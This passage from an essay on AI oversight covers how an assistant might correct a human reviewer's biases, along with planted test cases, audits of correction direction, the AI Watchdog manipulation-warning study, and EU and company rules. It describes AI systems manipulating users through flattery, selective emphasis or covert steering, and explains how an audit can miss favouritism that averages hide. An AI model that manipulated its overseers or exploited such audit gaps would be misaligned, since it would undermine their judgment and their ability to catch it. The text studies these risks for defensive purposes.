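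General consent means less at work than it seems to, because Lena may not feel free to turn down a tool her employer has bought. It matters more that she can refuse a particular correction without giving a reason.

### One review, step by step

The table sets out how an assistant working openly might handle the pump report. It combines methods that researchers have tested separately with steps that are only proposals. None of the studies described here tested the whole procedure.

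| Step | In Lena's case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the biases beforehand | Before any report arrives, she reads the assistant's instructions and asks it to check her for confirmation bias and anchoring | Proposal |
| She records a first judgment | The screen hides the agent's 90%. She reads the report and writes "65%", with her reasons | Tested, with mixed results |
| She sees the suspected bias and its grounds | The assistant points out that her reasons cite the complaints about the supplier but not the failures of older seals, and links to both pages | Partly tested |
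| She may refuse | She can dismiss the notice with one click. She rereads the page and changes her estimate to 50% | Partly tested |
| The same rule applies in both directions | The assistant would have sent a similar notice if she had ignored the complaints | Proposal |
| The system logs the correction | It keeps both estimates, the notice, its grounds and her response, and then reveals the 90% | Proposal |

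The evidence for having the overseer record her judgment before she sees the assistant's advice comes mainly from tests of forced pauses. These pauses reduced reliance on wrong advice in the meal experiment but did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions. The first judgment is also needed to measure how far the assistant moved her.

The notice gives no probability, because people are better at resisting a wrong AI when they see evidence without a verdict. It also refers to what Lena wrote and doesn't guess at her motives, because she can check whether her reasons left out a page but can hardly disprove a claim that she dislikes the supplier. The evidence in the notice doesn't prove that she was biased, since she may have read the page and thought it unimportant. If so, she can dismiss the notice.

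If a reviewer chooses which of her biases the assistant corrects, the bias blind spot makes her likely to leave out the ones that affect her most. Her employer could first show her how she did on cases with known answers, then let her choose. If reviewers can also refuse corrections, the most biased may refuse most often. Forbidding refusal would be worse, though, because reviewers would then have no defence against a wrong correction.

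If the procedure adds three minutes to each of Lena's 200 reports, that comes to ten hours a year, which is easy to justify for decisions about a water supply. It would be unworkable for a programmer who faces a permission prompt every few minutes.

### Checks from outside

Openness lets Lena inspect one correction, but she can't tell from one correction whether the assistant favours a side. Four outside checks would help.

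**The assistant should be independent** of the company whose system Lena is judging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue for a separate monitor because it does not share the chatbot provider's incentives. But an assistant from another company could easily share the agent's blind spots if both companies train their models on similar data. Suppose the assistant normally catches 80% of flaws, so it misses 20 out of 100 flawed reports. If it shares the agent's blind spots on half of those 100 reports, it misses all 50 of them and 10 of the rest, or 60 altogether. An outside assistant also needs access to confidential reports, and the one with the fewest ties to the agent's developer may not be the most capable.

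The employer can test reviewers by mixing reports with known answers into their ordinary work, as Anthropic did when it inserted a dangerous command into its testers' sessions. Some of these reports should be sound, to catch reviewers who reject everything. The employer could also plant wrong notices to see whether reviewers reject them. Staff should know that tests occur, but not when.

There are too few planted cases to judge one person quickly. If Lena gets ten flawed ones a year and catches six, her true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%. Fifty reviewers who together caught 300 out of 500 would give a much narrower range for the group, roughly 56% to 64%. Skilled staff have to write the cases, and someone has to make sure nobody acts on a fake report. Planted cases also can't reveal a kind of flaw their writers haven't thought of.

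**Regular unassisted sessions.** Every few months, Lena could review a batch of reports without the assistant. A falling score would suggest that she was losing skill, and a rising score that she was learning. The month-long headline study found hints of such a loss. Using old reports whose outcomes engineers already know would avoid risking new mistakes. But she may try harder when she knows it is a test, and a lower score might only mean a harder batch. The sessions also take her away from current work, and her employer can't learn from them how well she resists the assistant when it is on.

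**An audit of direction.** An auditor can use the logs to see which way the corrections push across all overseers. Let *b* be the average error of their first estimates on cases with known answers, and *D* the average change from first estimate to final estimate. Then:

remaining bias = b + D

If first estimates are 12 points too high and notices lower them by 10, the reviewers end up 2 points too high. If notices lower them by 20, the reviewers end up 8 points too low, and the assistant has replaced one bias with another. A large *D* is not suspicious by itself, because it may match a real bias. The formula works only if the cases with known answers resemble the rest. The auditor must also include cases in which the assistant kept quiet, or the audit would miss an assistant that corrects only some of the reviewers.

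An average can also hide favouritism. An assistant that raised every estimate for one supplier by 10 points and lowered every estimate for another by 10 could have a *D* of zero. Breaking the results down by supplier would expose this, though an auditor who tries 20 breakdowns should expect about one to look suspicious by chance.

The audit may do the most harm to the overseers' privacy. A log of every first guess, hesitation and refusal would let a manager see which overseers resist approving things. The auditor should therefore be able to study the overseers as a group without passing individual records to the people who decide on promotions. The auditor should also work for neither the assistant's maker nor the maker of the system under review.

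### Software that warns of manipulation

People do not reliably report manipulation. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 80% of participants did not flag a single manipulative message, although a button for flagging them was always on the screen. Flattery was especially hard to spot. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed the recommendations that came with it 77% of the time.

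The researchers' program, AI Watchdog, uses a separate model to check each of the chatbot's messages for five tactics. When it detects one, a cartoon dog barks, names the tactic and asks a question about the exchange. People followed fewer steered recommendations when they got warnings they could dismiss. The effect was clearest for a hotel that the chatbot praised even though it cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the people without the program chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings.

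People who got these warnings did not flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. The program seems to have changed their choices without teaching them to recognise the tactics, so an overseer would probably need to keep it running.

It also made many mistakes. Participants who could dismiss the warnings got about 13 each, including about four on messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such messages, so most of the four were probably false alarms. The main measure covered only steered recommendations, so it can't show whether people also became warier of good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a faulty monitor can turn people away from accurate information, and that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings. Changing how the warnings look slows this down.

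Preparing people beforehand takes less effort than monitoring every message. Briefings before the conversation lowered the share of steered recommendations that people followed from about 72% to about 60%. With 30 people per group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports a benefit from brief teaching, though this protection is useful to an overseer only if she can still accept a good argument.

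### Assistants that leave the reasoning to the overseer

Several authors want assistants that strengthen people's own reasoning, which would reduce the need for warnings. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that such tools should be "pre-conclusive", meaning they help users organise evidence, test hypotheses and compare options but leave the conclusion to them. Koon also argues that these tools address the problem of transfer, in which people learn to reason well on a course but may not do so elsewhere, because a tool can prompt good reasoning during the task itself. This would help Lena while she had the tool, but she might still not reason that way without it.

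Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, worry about gradual changes that users don't notice. Someone who talks to an agreeable AI every day may ask narrower questions, check less and feel surer without having learned anything new. The paper suggests habits for four moments:

1. Before starting, decide whether the AI is a tool or an adviser, and plan to consult another source if the decision has real consequences.
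2. During the conversation, ask for the strongest counterargument.
3. Over time, treat signs such as repeatedly rephrasing the same question as a cue to stop and look for alternatives.
4. Before acting, make at least one independent check, and wait a minimum time if the stakes are high.

These habits would take little effort, and Lena could use them with any assistant. But the third depends on noticing what is happening in a conversation, which most people in the AI Watchdog experiment failed to do. Logging her first and final estimates would make the drift easier to see.

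Koralus adds a reason to prefer questions to nudges when millions of people use the same AI. People learn partly by trying different things and seeing what works, and nudging everyone towards the same choice would reduce that variety. The same would happen on a smaller scale if one assistant nudged all of a company's reviewers the same way.

All three papers present design arguments, not experiments. The closest tests so far are discouraging. BIT's reflective assistant did not improve people's later decisions, and users of the Socratic chatbot in Jaidka and colleagues' study had no advantage a week later. Those assistants may have asked the wrong questions, or asked them for too short a time.

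### What laws and company rules require

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. The distortion can be either the aim or the effect, so a developer can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody intended the manipulation. An assistant that tricked Lena into approving a dangerous repair could therefore fall under the ban, but one that secretly reordered her evidence and led her to a harmless, correct verdict probably would not.

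Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, a disclosure that had no effect in their experiment. They consider the EU's political advertising rules a better model because these require advertisers to name the sponsor and, where they use personal data, to explain how they chose their audience. They also want any disclosure of a chatbot's purpose to be binding and open to audit, since a company could misstate that purpose.

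Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. An AI that serves as a safety component in a water supply counts as high-risk, though an agent that only writes maintenance reports might not. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as water supply safety components.

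The article mentions automation bias but not its opposite, algorithm aversion, so a company that corrected only for automation bias would push its reviewers towards rejecting the AI's output. Making reviewers aware of a bias is also a modest goal, since the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiments over-relied on the AI despite several warnings.

AI companies have also published rules for their own models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant, and treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda, including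 by selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts.

Anthropic's rule seems to forbid secretly using one of Lena's biases to cancel another, even for a good purpose. OpenAI's wording would rule out showing her only the findings that point to the power supply. Instructions like these can work. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But a written rule describes how a company wants its model to behave, and an employer would still need the logs and planted cases to check whether the model follows it.
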